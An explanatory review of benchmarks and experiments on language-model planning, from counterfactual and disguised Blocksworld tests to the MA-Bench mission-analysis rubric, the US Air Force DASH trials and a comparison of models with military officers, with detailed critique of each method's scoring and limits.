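Model A leads by 18 points on the original problems, but both models score 70% when all 200 answers are pooled. The drop in score from the original problems to the altered ones better shows how much each model relies on recall. Either score alone reflects planning ability, but also how well the model reads a packet, how hard the arithmetic is and how strict the marking is. Those other factors affect both versions about equally, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of their influence and leaves mainly the effect of familiarity.

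Answering by coin flip produces no drop in score between the familiar and altered versions of a question, because coin flips don't depend on familiarity, but a coin cannot plan either. The drop therefore measures reliance on the familiar version. To measure competence, the examiner also needs to count the pairs with both answers right.

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, developed the method on 11 tasks they call counterfactual, none of them military. Each task keeps the reasoning the same but changes a condition that holds in most text. The tasks included adding in base 9, where 7 plus 5 is written 13, judging chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped, and running programs in a language that counts from one instead of zero.

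A model might fail such a task because it missed the instruction, so Wu and colleagues added a much easier question about the changed rule, such as which number comes next in base 9. GPT-4 usually passed these checks. It also beat chance on most of the altered tasks, but did consistently and substantially worse than on the ordinary versions.

Some of that gap could be due to difficulty, since base 11 has an extra digit. But difficulty does not easily explain why the models added better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are rare in text but closer to ordinary base 10. The Modern War Institute essay cites a similar finding, that models tended to give the usual answer to a well-known logic puzzle even when a change to the puzzle meant that answer no longer fitted.

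Wu and colleagues also found that models that did better on the ordinary tasks mostly did better on the altered ones, and they concluded that reasoning and reciting lie on a continuum. The models they tested are now more than three years old, so the scores are out of date, but the method is still in use.

### Stacking blocks in disguise

The best-known test of planning in language models is Blocksworld, in which the solver has to turn one arrangement of stacked blocks into another. A hand can move one block at a time and can only pick up a block with nothing on top of it. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) contains 600 such problems, along with others about moving packages by truck and plane. A program checks each answer by carrying out the steps in order, so any plan that reaches the goal counts and grading requires no human judgment.

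GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the block problems. In a replanning test, the block being held unexpectedly ended up on another tower partway through the plan, and the model had to continue from there. It succeeded in 48.1% of cases.

*PlanBench* also contains disguised versions of the same problems, in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of the blocks and moves but the rules stay the same. A conventional planning program does equally well on both versions because it doesn't use the meanings of the names, but language models did worse on the disguised one. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that the best ordinary language model of the time solved 62.6% of the plain problems, and that none reached 5% on the disguised ones. GPT-4 still solved only 10% when the researchers gave it a key for translating the disguised words back.

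Kambhampati and colleagues took results like these as evidence that language models cannot plan by themselves and instead retrieve something close to a plan they have seen. They also argued that a model cannot be working through a hard problem as a search program does, because it uses the same amount of computation on each token whether the question is easy or hard. The models of the time could not make up for this by checking their own work. When GPT-4 criticised its own solutions to problems similar to map colouring, the results got worse because it rejected correct answers it had produced by chance. Kambhampati and colleagues proposed having the model suggest plans and a separate, reliable program test them and send back the errors.

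Valmeekam and colleagues tested o1-preview, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering, within a week of its release in September 2024. It solved 97.8% of the plain block problems, 52.8% of those in the established disguise and 37.3% of those in a new disguise made of random strings. They created the new disguise in case the established one had appeared in the training data. The lower score on the new disguise is consistent with that possibility, though random strings are also harder to read.

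o1-preview solved only 23.6% of undisguised problems that needed at least 20 steps. When problems had no solution, it recognised 27% as impossible and produced a complete plan for 54%. The port with the 12-hour closing time would expose this mistake. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), from the same research group, described earlier models as approximate retrievers and o1 as an approximate reasoner, a much better but still fallible source of candidate plans.

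### Reasoning models since 2025

Corrêa and colleagues tested newer models on 360 much harder problems, generating new ones so that no model could have seen them. Some have hundreds of blocks, compared with at most five in *PlanBench*. They also ran Scorpion Maidu for comparison, a conventional program that had won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition.

| | Solved with normal names | Solved in disguise | Change |
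|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The strongest model beat the competition winner on the normal versions and nearly matched it on the disguised ones. The higher-scoring models in the table also dropped less on the disguised versions, which is hard to explain if they had merely memorised more.

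Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the eight disguised problem types, but this seems to have helped it little. Across the four types it recognised, it solved seven fewer problems when they were disguised, and it also solved seven fewer across the four it did not recognise. Some of this drop may be unrelated to memory, because the model wrote much longer reasoning for the disguised problems and sometimes reached its output limit.

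The claim that language models cannot plan is therefore wrong about current models, at least on problems of this kind. The argument from fixed computation doesn't apply to a model that can write tens of thousands of tokens before it answers, and Kambhampati and colleagues had already conceded in a footnote that training on worked steps changes the question. But their practical advice is still useful, because there is still no guarantee that a language model's plan is valid, and the conventional programs solve some of these problems in seconds on one ordinary processor.

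A valid plan may still be a poor one. In *Verifiable Efficiency Limits of Innate LLM Planning in Sliding Puzzles* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5.5 solved every board in the main trials without tools or feedback. They had been asked for the shortest solution, but their plans averaged about 8, 10 and 13 moves too long, respectively. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, solved 58% of the boards.

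Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) looked at the same weakness by changing the structure of a problem. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, they asked Gemini 3 Pro to dig particular blocks out of many towers and stack them. The model found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100 target blocks. It also found shortest plans when they rewrote the problem as an abstract graph with no mention of blocks, though it began to fail earlier.

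A follow-up test put two target blocks in each tower, so that the usual method of clearing the tower and stacking the block no longer gave the shortest plan. The model still solved about 58% of the problems, but the share it solved in the fewest moves fell from 21% to 10%. It appears to have fallen back on the familiar method. The 21% is also hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the model as near-perfect at finding the shortest plan.

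Older models remain sensitive to vocabulary. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) gave Qwen 2.5-72B, an open model from 2024, the same 40 block problems repeatedly, replacing another quarter of the names with meaningless ones each time. It solved 27 with normal names and 16 when every name was meaningless. Forty pairs are too few to trust the results in between, but the design is a clean example of paired scoring because each problem's shortest solution stays the same.

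Scores are lower when a model has to plan work with software tools, which is somewhat closer to what a staff does. In *PlanBench-XL* (2026), where models must find and combine tools from a very large collection, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 77% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 completed 52%. The best result in *DisasterBench* (2026), which tests planned sequences of tool calls, was about 73%. That test requires an exact match with a reference answer, so it may mark some workable plans as wrong. *Agent Planning Benchmark* (2026) reports that models are better at choosing the next step from the latest feedback than at planning several steps ahead under constraints that only matter later. A staff has to plan ahead in this way before anything has happened. The published results for these three tests do not include GPT-6 Astra or the other models that solved every sliding puzzle, so they may understate what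 is possible now.

### What puzzles leave out

Formal puzzles and military plans are both built from actions that have conditions to meet beforehand and effects that change what can happen next. A ship can sail only if it is at the pier, the port is open and no more than 100 people are aboard, and once it has sailed it is no longer there for the next load. Somebody who can't keep track of two ships in a puzzle can't plan an evacuation, so failure on these tests counts against a model's planning ability more than success counts in its favor.

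In a puzzle, the solver starts with complete lists of true facts and permitted moves. In the port, the staff is assuming that the second ship's engine works and estimating the size of the crowd, and its orders may not mention the option of asking for a third ship. The staff has to formulate the problem before it can solve it. Even the timetable goes beyond most of these tests, because Corrêa and colleagues leave planning with durations and quantities for future work.

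Block-stacking tests also have no opponent. In most military operations, an enemy is trying to make the plan fail and will adapt once they see it begin. The shortest plan may then be the worst choice because the enemy expected it.

Finally, military plans are harder to grade than block-stacking puzzles, which a program can check, because officers can disagree about whether a plan is sound. For example, a commander could defend sending the two ships together or separately. Paired versions can still help, since an examiner can change the closing time in a planning packet as easily as in a puzzle. But an expert must then judge how much the plan should have changed, and experts may disagree about that too.

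## Reading a situation and stating the problem

*MA-Bench*, which Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues at the companies Scale AI and Data Machines released in October 2026, grades a mission analysis with a list of yes-or-no questions, usually more than a hundred, instead of a single verdict. It relies on the fact that two officers who disagree about whether a plan is sound may still agree on narrower questions, such as whether it mentions that the port closes at hour 12.

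Planners seem to use models most readily for mission analysis. In War on the Rocks, a teacher and a graduate of a military planning course report that student teams were far more likely to use an AI tool early in planning, especially during mission analysis, than in later steps.

### Ten invented crises

Planning experts wrote ten scenarios for the benchmark, with real countries and governments but invented events. Each comes with a planning packet of ten to twelve documents, including lists of forces, a country study and the commander's first guidance. The packets range from about the length of a long magazine article to that of a short book. A brief earns marks if it identifies unconfirmed reports and conflicting figures.

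In a scenario called Gulf Guardian, the United States wants to protect civilians in Cuba after Russia and China have vetoed a United Nations resolution. The president declares a no-fly zone. The staff must also prepare plans for regime change, which would go ahead only if national leaders approved them. A good brief has to keep the two efforts separate, because any sign of regime change would support the claim that protecting civilians is a pretext for invasion.

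The model acts as lead planner and writes one brief of no more than 3,000 words. Its instructions list the twelve sections the brief must cover, from the higher headquarters' intent to the criteria for comparing courses of action. The model therefore has to work out what belongs under each heading in this crisis, but doesn't have to recall what doctrine puts in a mission analysis.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested 20 models, each of which wrote at least three briefs per scenario. The main comparison covers 16 of the models, and the pooled figures come from their 540 briefs. The other four are smaller or older related models.

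### From a brief to a score

The experts also wrote 1,257 rubric items, 74 to 170 per scenario. Every item covers one point, has a yes-or-no answer, and cites the packet or doctrine. Credentialed planners reviewed the items, and the team froze them before testing any model.

The items fall into three groups according to where the answer comes from. The examples here apply the same grouping to the port evacuation and are not from the benchmark.

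| Type of item | Where the answer is | Number | Example from the port |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | In a single document | 400 | Each ship has 100 seats |
| Combined | Spread over several documents | 406 | Two ships can lift 800 people before the deadline |
| Inferred | In no document; the planner has to work it out | 451 | The plan fails if the second ship breaks down early |

Of the 1,257 items, 1,100 describe something a good brief should contain, and 157 describe a mistake it should avoid, such as presenting a moderate-confidence intelligence assessment as established fact.

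Each item has a weight. A required item is worth 9 points if leaving it out would break the analysis, 5 if that would seriously weaken it, and 2 if it is a useful extra. A mistake costs 5 points if the staff could recover from it and 9 if it is critical. The score for a brief is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{weight of required items met} - \text{weight of mistakes made}}{\text{total weight of all required items}}$$

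Suppose a rubric has three required items, worth 9, 5 and 2 points for a total of 16, and one mistake that deducts 9 points.

- A brief that meets the first two and avoids the mistake scores (9 + 5) / 16 = 0.875.
- A brief that meets all three but makes the mistake scores (16 − 9) / 16, or about 0.44.
- A brief that meets none and makes the mistake scores −9 / 16, or about −0.56.

A critical mistake can therefore lower a brief's score far more than leaving out a minor point. The team lets scores go below zero because a minimum of zero would hide how much mistakes lowered them. The exact weights barely affect the ranking, since counting correct items without weighting them puts the models in almost the same order.

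GPT-5.6 grades each brief using a rubric that contains the correct answer to each item. It does not receive the packet, so the grade depends on the experts' reading of the scenario instead of GPT-5.6's. It gives no partial credit, so a brief that names two of three required points fails the item.

### What the models got right

Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 did best. The table shows the top five models and two from near the bottom. The interval after each score shows how much that score might change with a different set of ten scenarios.

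| Model | All items right | Required items met | Mistakes per brief | Weighted score (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 62% | 59% | 3.5 | 0.574 (0.504 to 0.646) |
| Grok 4.6 | 58% | 55% | 4.1 | 0.540 (0.458 to 0.625) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 56% | 53% | 4.0 | 0.514 (0.427 to 0.600) |
| GLM-5.3 | 56% | 52% | 3.4 | 0.505 (0.431 to 0.579) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53% | 49% | 3.1 | 0.485 (0.411 to 0.556) |
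| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 36% | 5.0 | 0.340 (0.256 to 0.425) |
| Gemma 4 31B | 38% | 32% | 4.5 | 0.302 (0.229 to 0.380) |

The headline figure of 62% slightly overstates performance because it counts avoided mistakes as correct answers. A blank brief would get about 12% of the items right because it contains no mistakes. Muse Spark's briefs included 59% of the required content.

A model's ability to solve a problem that someone else has written out seems to be a poor guide to its ability to find the problem in a packet. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more of Corrêa and colleagues' undisguised formal planning problems than a competition-winning planning program did, but it came seventeenth out of 20 here. Its briefs averaged only about 2,100 words, which may have lowered its score. But when the team removed the word limit, the model wrote even less and scored slightly lower.

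Across the sixteen main models, briefs met 58% of the stated items, 49% of the combined items and 33% of the inferred ones. Every model showed the same decline, and more reasoning effort made little difference.

Results also varied by section. Briefs met 72% of the required items on constraints and restraints, which orders tend to spell out. They met only 38% of those on decision points and 31% of those on the commander's critical information requirements, which are what a commander needs to find out to make a coming decision. In the port, one would be whether the second ship is still running at hour 6, because the answer determines whether to ask for a replacement. A planner has to foresee that decision before writing the requirement.

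### Three failures in one brief

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trace several failures in a brief that Claude Opus 5 wrote for Gulf Guardian. One was a missed inference. One rubric item required the brief to explain how protecting civilians would weaken the Cuban government's centre of gravity, a military term for a side's source of strength. The government in this scenario stays in power through coercion and by blaming others for the killings, so protecting people and exposing what happened would undermine both. The brief listed the government's weaknesses in one section and called for the release of evidence in another, but it never connected the two, and the judge marked the item as failed.

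The brief also left out information that required no inference. A table in the packet lists five governments that have offered patrols or coordination, two more that are willing to receive Cubans, and the UN refugee agency. The brief cited the relevant paragraph three times but referred only to "willing regional partners", and its section on known facts left the partners out. It lost 5 points because the rubric required their names. Another of the model's three briefs for the same scenario named all seven governments, so the model could find the fact and fit it within the word limit.

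The brief came close to meeting the rubric on information requirements. It included a sensible question about whether an aircraft carrier group and an amphibious group would be available, but did not say how the answer would be used. The rubric also required asking whether the plans for landing ashore and for regime change were ready, and tying the question to the recommendation that the commander would make to national leaders.

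In most failures, as in these, the brief left something out. The team sorted the judge's explanations for 31,882 failed items by keyword and classed 60% as omissions, 8% as incomplete, and under 2% as wrong or unsupported. The keyword rules could not classify 28%, so the share of omissions could be higher. An officer reading such a brief would find few sentences to correct, which makes its gaps harder to notice.

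### Whether the grades are reliable

Four credentialed planners checked the grading by each judging the same 190 item verdicts, taken from ten briefs, with the same information as the judge. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They split two against two on 26 verdicts. Breaking a mission analysis into small questions leaves less room for disagreement, but the planners still disagreed often.

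Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues reply that the judge behaves much like a fifth planner. Adding it to the panel leaves kappa almost unchanged, at 0.41, and it agreed with the planners' majority on 78% of the 164 verdicts where there was one. Judge models from Google and Anthropic ranked the models in nearly the same order, and no judge favoured its own company's models by more than 0.03. This is good evidence that the ranking does not depend on one grader, but weaker evidence about the level of the scores, because the other two judges gave higher scores overall.

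The judge is more reliable on missing content than on mistakes. The planners' majority failed about 73 of 122 required items, and the judge failed about 71. For the items that describe mistakes, the planners found the mistake in about 7 of 42 cases and the judge in about 19.

Part of that difference may come from confusing wording. A "pass" on one of these items means that the brief made the mistake, which is the reverse of what a grader would expect, and the team later corrected thirteen items that were worded the opposite way. The judge's reporting format also inflates the count. The judge lists only the items a brief fails, and the scoring treats everything else as a pass. If the judge omits a mistake that the brief avoided, the brief loses points as if it had made it. The figure of three to five mistakes per brief is therefore probably too high.

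The benchmark can also miss errors that an officer would catch. Its judge doesn't have the packet, so an invented fact lowers a brief's score only if it breaks one of the rubric's items. This partly explains why the share of wrong content in *MA-Bench* is low. Three officers from a brigade of the 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute, report the kinds of errors that the judge could miss. When they used AI tools to plan during an exercise in Louisiana, they found wrong unit names, made-up names for control measures (the lines and areas that coordinate units on a map), and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes.

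### No human brief to compare

The planners graded briefs but did not write any, so nobody knows what a competent staff would score. A perfect score may be impossible, because the average scenario has 110 required items, which leaves about 27 words for each in a 3,000-word brief. One sentence can satisfy several items, but experienced officers might still leave out many.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues answer that real packets are too sensitive to use and human briefs take too long to write, so they spent the experts' time on the rubric. They accept that the study does not show that a higher score means a better mission analysis. Testing this would require experts to rate whole briefs against the packets, and a few human briefs would help in interpreting the scores.

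*Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by an instructor and a student at the US Army's Command and General Staff College, describes a small trial there. Fourteen students wrote a mission analysis by the usual method, while two others used a set of AI agents, which are models given particular roles and documents. The 14 took about five hours and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. The totals were about 70 person-hours for the larger group and four for the pair.

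In the trial, the AI-assisted brief was rated 60% equivalent to the human one, or 90% without the slides that depended on maps and diagrams, which the agents could not draw. Its problem and mission statements were clearer than those in the human brief, but it omitted the whole risk assessment section. The pair blamed this omission on their own instructions to the agents.

These percentages are hard to interpret. An exact match with the students' work counted as 100%, so the AI could not earn credit for anything it did better, and the article does not explain who did the scoring or how. The trial covered one scenario and one staff. The agents also ran on models comparable to GPT-4.1, which is much less capable than the models in *MA-Bench*. The trial suggests that two people with a model can produce much of the text that a larger staff would, but it does not provide the missing human score.

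Models may also look worse than they should when compared with an imaginary perfect staff, because tired officers overlook stated facts too. The brigade officers in Louisiana thought an AI tool extracted tasks and constraints from an order faster than people did, and with fewer errors than "manual scanning", but this was their impression, not a measurement.

### Word limits, content filters and commercial interests

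Of the 540 briefs in the main comparison, 255 exceeded the 3,000-word limit, and the team discarded the excess before grading. The instructions put known facts tenth of the twelve sections, so a brief that followed that order could lose some of them in the cut. The cut does not explain the poor results on information requirements, which come fifth and had a pass rate of 28% even among the 285 briefs within the limit.

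Models scored 0.098 higher on average with no length limit. Claude Opus 5 rose from 0.514 to 0.699 and ranked first. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues wanted the limit to stop scores from depending on length. They also defend it because real staff briefs are about that long and the instructions warned models about it. They say the capped test measures prioritisation as well as knowledge. That is reasonable for a test of staff work, but it means the capped scores understate how much the models understood.

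Ten scenarios are also too few to separate models with similar scores. The intervals extend about 0.08 on either side of each score, so Muse Spark is clearly ahead of Gemma 4 31B but not of Claude Opus 5. The team acknowledges this limitation and that the test covers only one step of one country's planning process.

The provider's content filter distorted Claude Fable 5.1's result by stopping nine of its 50 briefs mid-sentence (all five for one scenario and four of five for another). The team graded these fragments as they stood, arguing that declining two crises in ten is a real property of a planning system. That score is useful to a headquarters choosing software, but the score without those nine briefs is a better measure of what the model has learned. It is 0.510, about level with Claude Opus 5.

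Scale AI also has a commercial interest in how these results look. Its *Thunderforge AI for American Defense* announces a Pentagon programme in which the company and its partners supply AI agents to planners at two major US commands. According to Breaking Defense (2025), the software is meant to automate many staff processes, help draft plans and run wargames. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), an article on the company's website, compares language models used alone to clever junior staffers and argues that the military needs networks of agents. Low scores for single models support that argument, and *MA-Bench* can also grade agent systems.

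Scale AI's advertising makes larger claims on less evidence. *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster* offers command staffs a guide to using the company's agents. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a Breaking Defense item about the guide, attributes the 36% to independent tests of mission analysis but does not name the organisation that ran them.

Scale AI is also connected to the model that came first, Muse Spark, because Meta, which makes it, bought a 49% stake in Scale AI in 2025 and hired its chief executive. Muse Spark ranked first with both the OpenAI and Google judges in the capped test, so the grading itself does not seem to have favoured it. Outsiders can also check the released briefs and verdicts.

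### Missed facts and missing judgement

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that models describe a situation far better than they anticipate the decisions it will require. Models also score well on questions about doctrine, so poor judgement could explain some of their errors, and their scores did fall from 58% on stated items to 33% on inferred ones. But poor judgement doesn't explain why they missed 42% of the stated items, which required no inference.

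The models probably left out some inferences they were able to make, for the same reasons they missed stated facts. The word limit and the lack of partial credit would lower both pass rates. The 33% pass rate on inferred items is therefore not a direct measure of how often models can draw the right conclusion. The 25-point gap between the two rates better reflects how much having to infer something lowers the pass rate, but it is still a rough estimate because the stated and inferred items are not matched pairs like the two versions of the port problem.

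The division between stated and inferred items is also less clear than the pass rates suggest. One item that the team publishes as an example of an inference tests whether the brief identifies the tension between protecting civilians and planning for regime change. To pass, the brief must explain the need to keep the two apart "in fact and in perception", but the packet gives that instruction in the same words. A model could pass this item by careful copying, so failing it may be another case of a missed fact. One example does not show how common this is among the 451 inferred items.

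The missed facts could also be failures of judgement about what to include. No staff can fit a whole packet into 3,000 words, so it has to decide which facts the commander needs. Claude Opus 5 named the seven partner governments in one brief and left them out of another, which looks more like inconsistent selection than an inability to read. But leaving them out may also have been defensible. The rubric's writers thought the names important, but another planner might have used the space for something else. Without briefs written by human planners, nobody can tell how often good planners would leave the names out.

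An examiner could separate these explanations by questioning the model after it has written its brief. If it can name the partner governments when asked, it had read the fact and left it out. If it can explain what happens when the second ship breaks down, it could make the inference but did not identify it as important. The higher scores without a word limit suggest that models leave out much that they could have included. An experienced officer could get this information with the right questions, but a newcomer may not know to ask about the second ship.

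## Courses of action compared with those of human planners

*MA-Bench* has no human briefs for comparison, but several studies of the next planning step, course of action development, compare software with military personnel. The best known are the three DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) experiments, which the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. In the last one, 97% of the options from the best software were usable, compared with 48% of those from people.

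Results like these mix three qualities. Speed is how quickly a planner produces options. Validity is whether an option respects the stated constraints, such as the number of seats or the amount of fuel. Judgement is whether the option is still sensible given the considerations nobody stated.

A planner can produce valid plans quickly without having judgement. In the port evacuation, a short program could almost instantly list all 175,588 timetables in which the two ships carry six full loads, leaving on the hour and before hour 24. Every timetable would be valid, but they would all fail if the second ship's engine were out of order, because one ship alone can carry only four of the loads.

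### DASH-1 and DASH-2

Most of the people in the DASH experiments were battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during an operation. For DASH-1, in April 2025, four companies and an Air Force coding team built tools that suggested which actions, such as an attack, a rescue or a resupply, were possible, permissible and desirable in a given situation. US and Canadian crews worked through one simulated scenario without the tools and then a similar one with them.

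*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), the official account, reports that the tools cut average decision time seven-fold and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Crews always used the tools on their second attempt, so practice may explain some of the gain.

DASH-2, in July, covered the narrower task of matching weapons to targets that had already been identified. Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while operators needed about 16 minutes for three. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculates that the software was 400 times faster. Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* reports that two vendors each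 generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, and that the software was as accurate as people.

The general's account was more guarded than the official release. He said that some of the machine's plans were not viable and that the errors were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, he gave the example of a plan that relied on an infrared sensor without accounting for cloudy weather. The headline calls such errors hallucinations, although in this example the software overlooked a condition rather than inventing a fact.

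Both accounts can be true, because people make errors too, and a tool that matches them will still propose some plans that fail. This is a bigger problem for the tool because it produces so many options. Henley mentions one case in which 70% of the recommendations were valid and a single change to the algorithm would have raised the figure above 90%. If 70% of one vendor's 6,000 solutions were valid, the other 1,800 would be wrong, or about 90 for each problem. The eight seconds do not include the time an officer would need to find them. The tools ranked their options by preference, as DefenseScoop describes, but that helps only if the bad ones rank near the bottom.

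The general blamed errors such as the infrared one on the development time, saying that two weeks were not enough to build in every relevant factor. A program will reject the infrared plan only if it has a rule about cloud. Someone has to know in advance that cloud matters and write that rule, so that person's judgement raises the software's validity score.

### What the 97% measures

In DASH-3, in September 2025, people and software produced complete courses of action for problems that included planning an airstrike, moving aircraft away from a damaged base, investigating an unexplained electromagnetic signal and protecting a disabled Navy ship. According to Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, people took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their options were "viable and tactically valid". The software could produce options in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's options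 met the same standard.

According to War on the Rocks, a viable option was essentially one that could work given constraints such as fuel and the mix of forces. The 97% therefore measures validity. The Air Force graded the options, but the published accounts do not identify the graders, mention any blinding or give the number of options behind either percentage.

Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the experiment, gave most of the reasons for caution in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The operators were mostly trained for air operations, but the organisers deliberately gave them problems that also involved other forces and kept them under stress. One junior participant had two years of training and no experience of electronic warfare. The operators also had to use unclassified substitutes for their usual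 networks and data.

People and software received the same briefing of about 20 pages, which ranged from the commander's intent to tables of equipment performance. Ohlund said that the operators often forgot or misremembered it under pressure, whereas "the computer does not forget". Part of the gap between 48% and 97% is therefore due to memory. A staff with time to look things up would probably have done better.

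Breaking Defense points out in the software's favour that the tools had no military education or headquarters experience, so the scenario was as new to them as it was to the operators. But the company behind the winning tool had standardised the data, adjusted every spreadsheet and translated the written passages into a form its software could use, and nobody did the same for the operators.

The 97% is also the score of the best of six companies' tools, while the 48% is for people in general. Picking the luckiest of six tools cannot explain a gap this large. If each tool had produced 20 options, each with a 48% chance of being valid, the best tool would have scored about 62% on average. However, the other five tools may have been far less accurate than the best one, and the Air Force has not published their scores.

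Henley explains that the simulation could not fully include weather in any of the DASH experiments, so staff announced its effects manually, for example by closing an airfield. The DASH-3 score is therefore poor evidence that developers had fixed the kind of error the general described after DASH-2.

DASH-3 is still good evidence that well-prepared software can satisfy many stated constraints faster and more reliably than hurried people. Real planners also work under time pressure, and they make bad plans when they forget part of a briefing. But developing courses of action is only one of 13 steps in the Air Force's model for producing an executable plan, and Ohlund said that none of the six tools was ready for operational use. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, one of the operators, described some of the outputs as "about 80% solutions" that people could build on.

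### Whether the DASH tools were language models

None of these accounts identifies the winning tool or explains how it worked. Ohlund said that his team saw no hallucinations in DASH-3 but remained watchful, particularly about language models that may not know military jargon. His remark suggests that some of the tools used language models. The company Raft has confirmed that its tool did, but nothing connects that tool with the 97% figure. *Raft's agentic AI battle management capability showcased by US Air Force*, in Defense and Munitions, describes a platform that combines language models with AI agents and software that merges data from different sensors.

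The DASH-1 tools also relied on a structure the Air Force had designed. Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* describes software that divides an operation into entities, such as a friendly unit or an event, and proposes actions towards each. Dividing the problem this way is a large part of planning, and the Air Force had been working on it since 2022.

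Some details suggest that the DASH tools were conventional software rather than language models. A program that searches through combinations can easily produce thousands of solutions an hour. The winning company in DASH-3 also had to translate the written passages for its tool, although language models are best at reading prose. Neither detail is conclusive, because a company can run many copies of a language model at once and can use one to do the translating. The DASH results therefore don't show what a model learns about planning from text. The Air Force has continued the series, and *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports on an exercise that tested joint work between the Air Force and the Space Force.

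### Officers and models on ten disguised battles

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models for Military Decision-Making* (Doumanas, Soularidis and Kotis, 2026), a study from the University of the Aegean in Greece, compared three language models (OpenAI's o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1) with six officers. The officers were two newly commissioned second lieutenants, two captains with about 15 years of service, and two colonels with more than 32.

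The ten scenarios came from the website of a company that sells wargame miniatures. The researchers removed names, dates and places and replaced particular tanks with descriptions such as "medium tank". Models and officers then answered the same questions. They assessed both sides, proposed three opening strategies for each, staged a debate among advisers, adapted a plan when something went wrong, and explained the outcome.

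Two other officers marked the answers without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They checked each answer against a list of about 30 facts for that scenario, such as the capture of an objective or the effect of a delay. They agreed on 91% of their decisions. The score, called F1, combines precision (the share of a participant's claims that were correct) with recall (here meaning the share of the listed facts that the participant stated):

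$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

In the first scenario, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output contained 23 of the 30 facts and two false claims. This gives a precision of 0.92 (23/25), a recall of 0.77 (23/30), and an F1 of 0.84. The table gives averages over all ten scenarios.

| Participant | Precision | Recall | F1 | Time per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
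| Captain 2 | 0.923 | 0.869 | 0.893 | 81 minutes |
| Colonel 1 | 0.912 | 0.859 | 0.882 | 64 minutes |
| Colonel 2 | 0.917 | 0.841 | 0.876 | 58 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.920 | 0.838 | 0.874 | 55 seconds |
| o3 | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.865 | 2.4 minutes |
| Captain 1 | 0.895 | 0.835 | 0.860 | 105 minutes |
| Second lieutenant 1 | 0.903 | 0.809 | 0.849 | 160 minutes |
| Second lieutenant 2 | 0.913 | 0.795 | 0.847 | 154 minutes |
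| DeepSeek R1 | 0.872 | 0.753 | 0.806 | 2.8 minutes |

Two of the three models scored within the officers' range and took a small fraction of the time. Doumanas and colleagues ran no statistical tests and treat the similarity in scores as descriptive only, which is sensible with six officers. All three models date from early 2025, and their developers have since released much stronger ones.

The officers' scores raise doubts about what the test measures. The colonels averaged 0.879 and the new lieutenants 0.848, a difference of only 0.03 despite three decades of service. This is more likely because the test misses most of what experience adds to planning than because experience adds little. Participants earned marks for stating facts that were on a list, so a good plan with a brief explanation would score badly. Testing the plans themselves would require either experts to judge each one as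 a whole or a simulator, as in trials of a planning tool called COA-GPT.

The scenarios also listed each side's weaknesses, main difficulties and general strategy, all of which a staff would normally have to work out. That may be why all nine participants picked the right winner in all ten scenarios.

Doumanas and colleagues asked the models to name each battle, to rule out recall. None succeeded, and the researchers concluded that the answers came from reasoning, but this check is weaker than it looks. One model compared the first scenario, based on the fighting at Salerno in 1943, with river crossings in the Second World War, so it had identified the right war. Other scenarios describe battles that never took place, including a clash between NATO and the Warsaw Pact in Germany in 1977 and a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia in 1969. No model could have recognised these as history, and the answer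 key for them can only reflect somebody's idea of what would have happened. The original game scenarios are free to download, so a model may also have seen them in training.

Each model answered every scenario five times in separate sessions, and the researchers scored only the fifth answer. The paper gives two explanations for this choice. According to one passage, the fifth answer was the most complete and coherent, which would mean that the models were marked on their best attempt while the officers had only one. According to another, the researchers chose the fifth before they started, which would be fair. They published all five answers, so others can check how much the choice matters.

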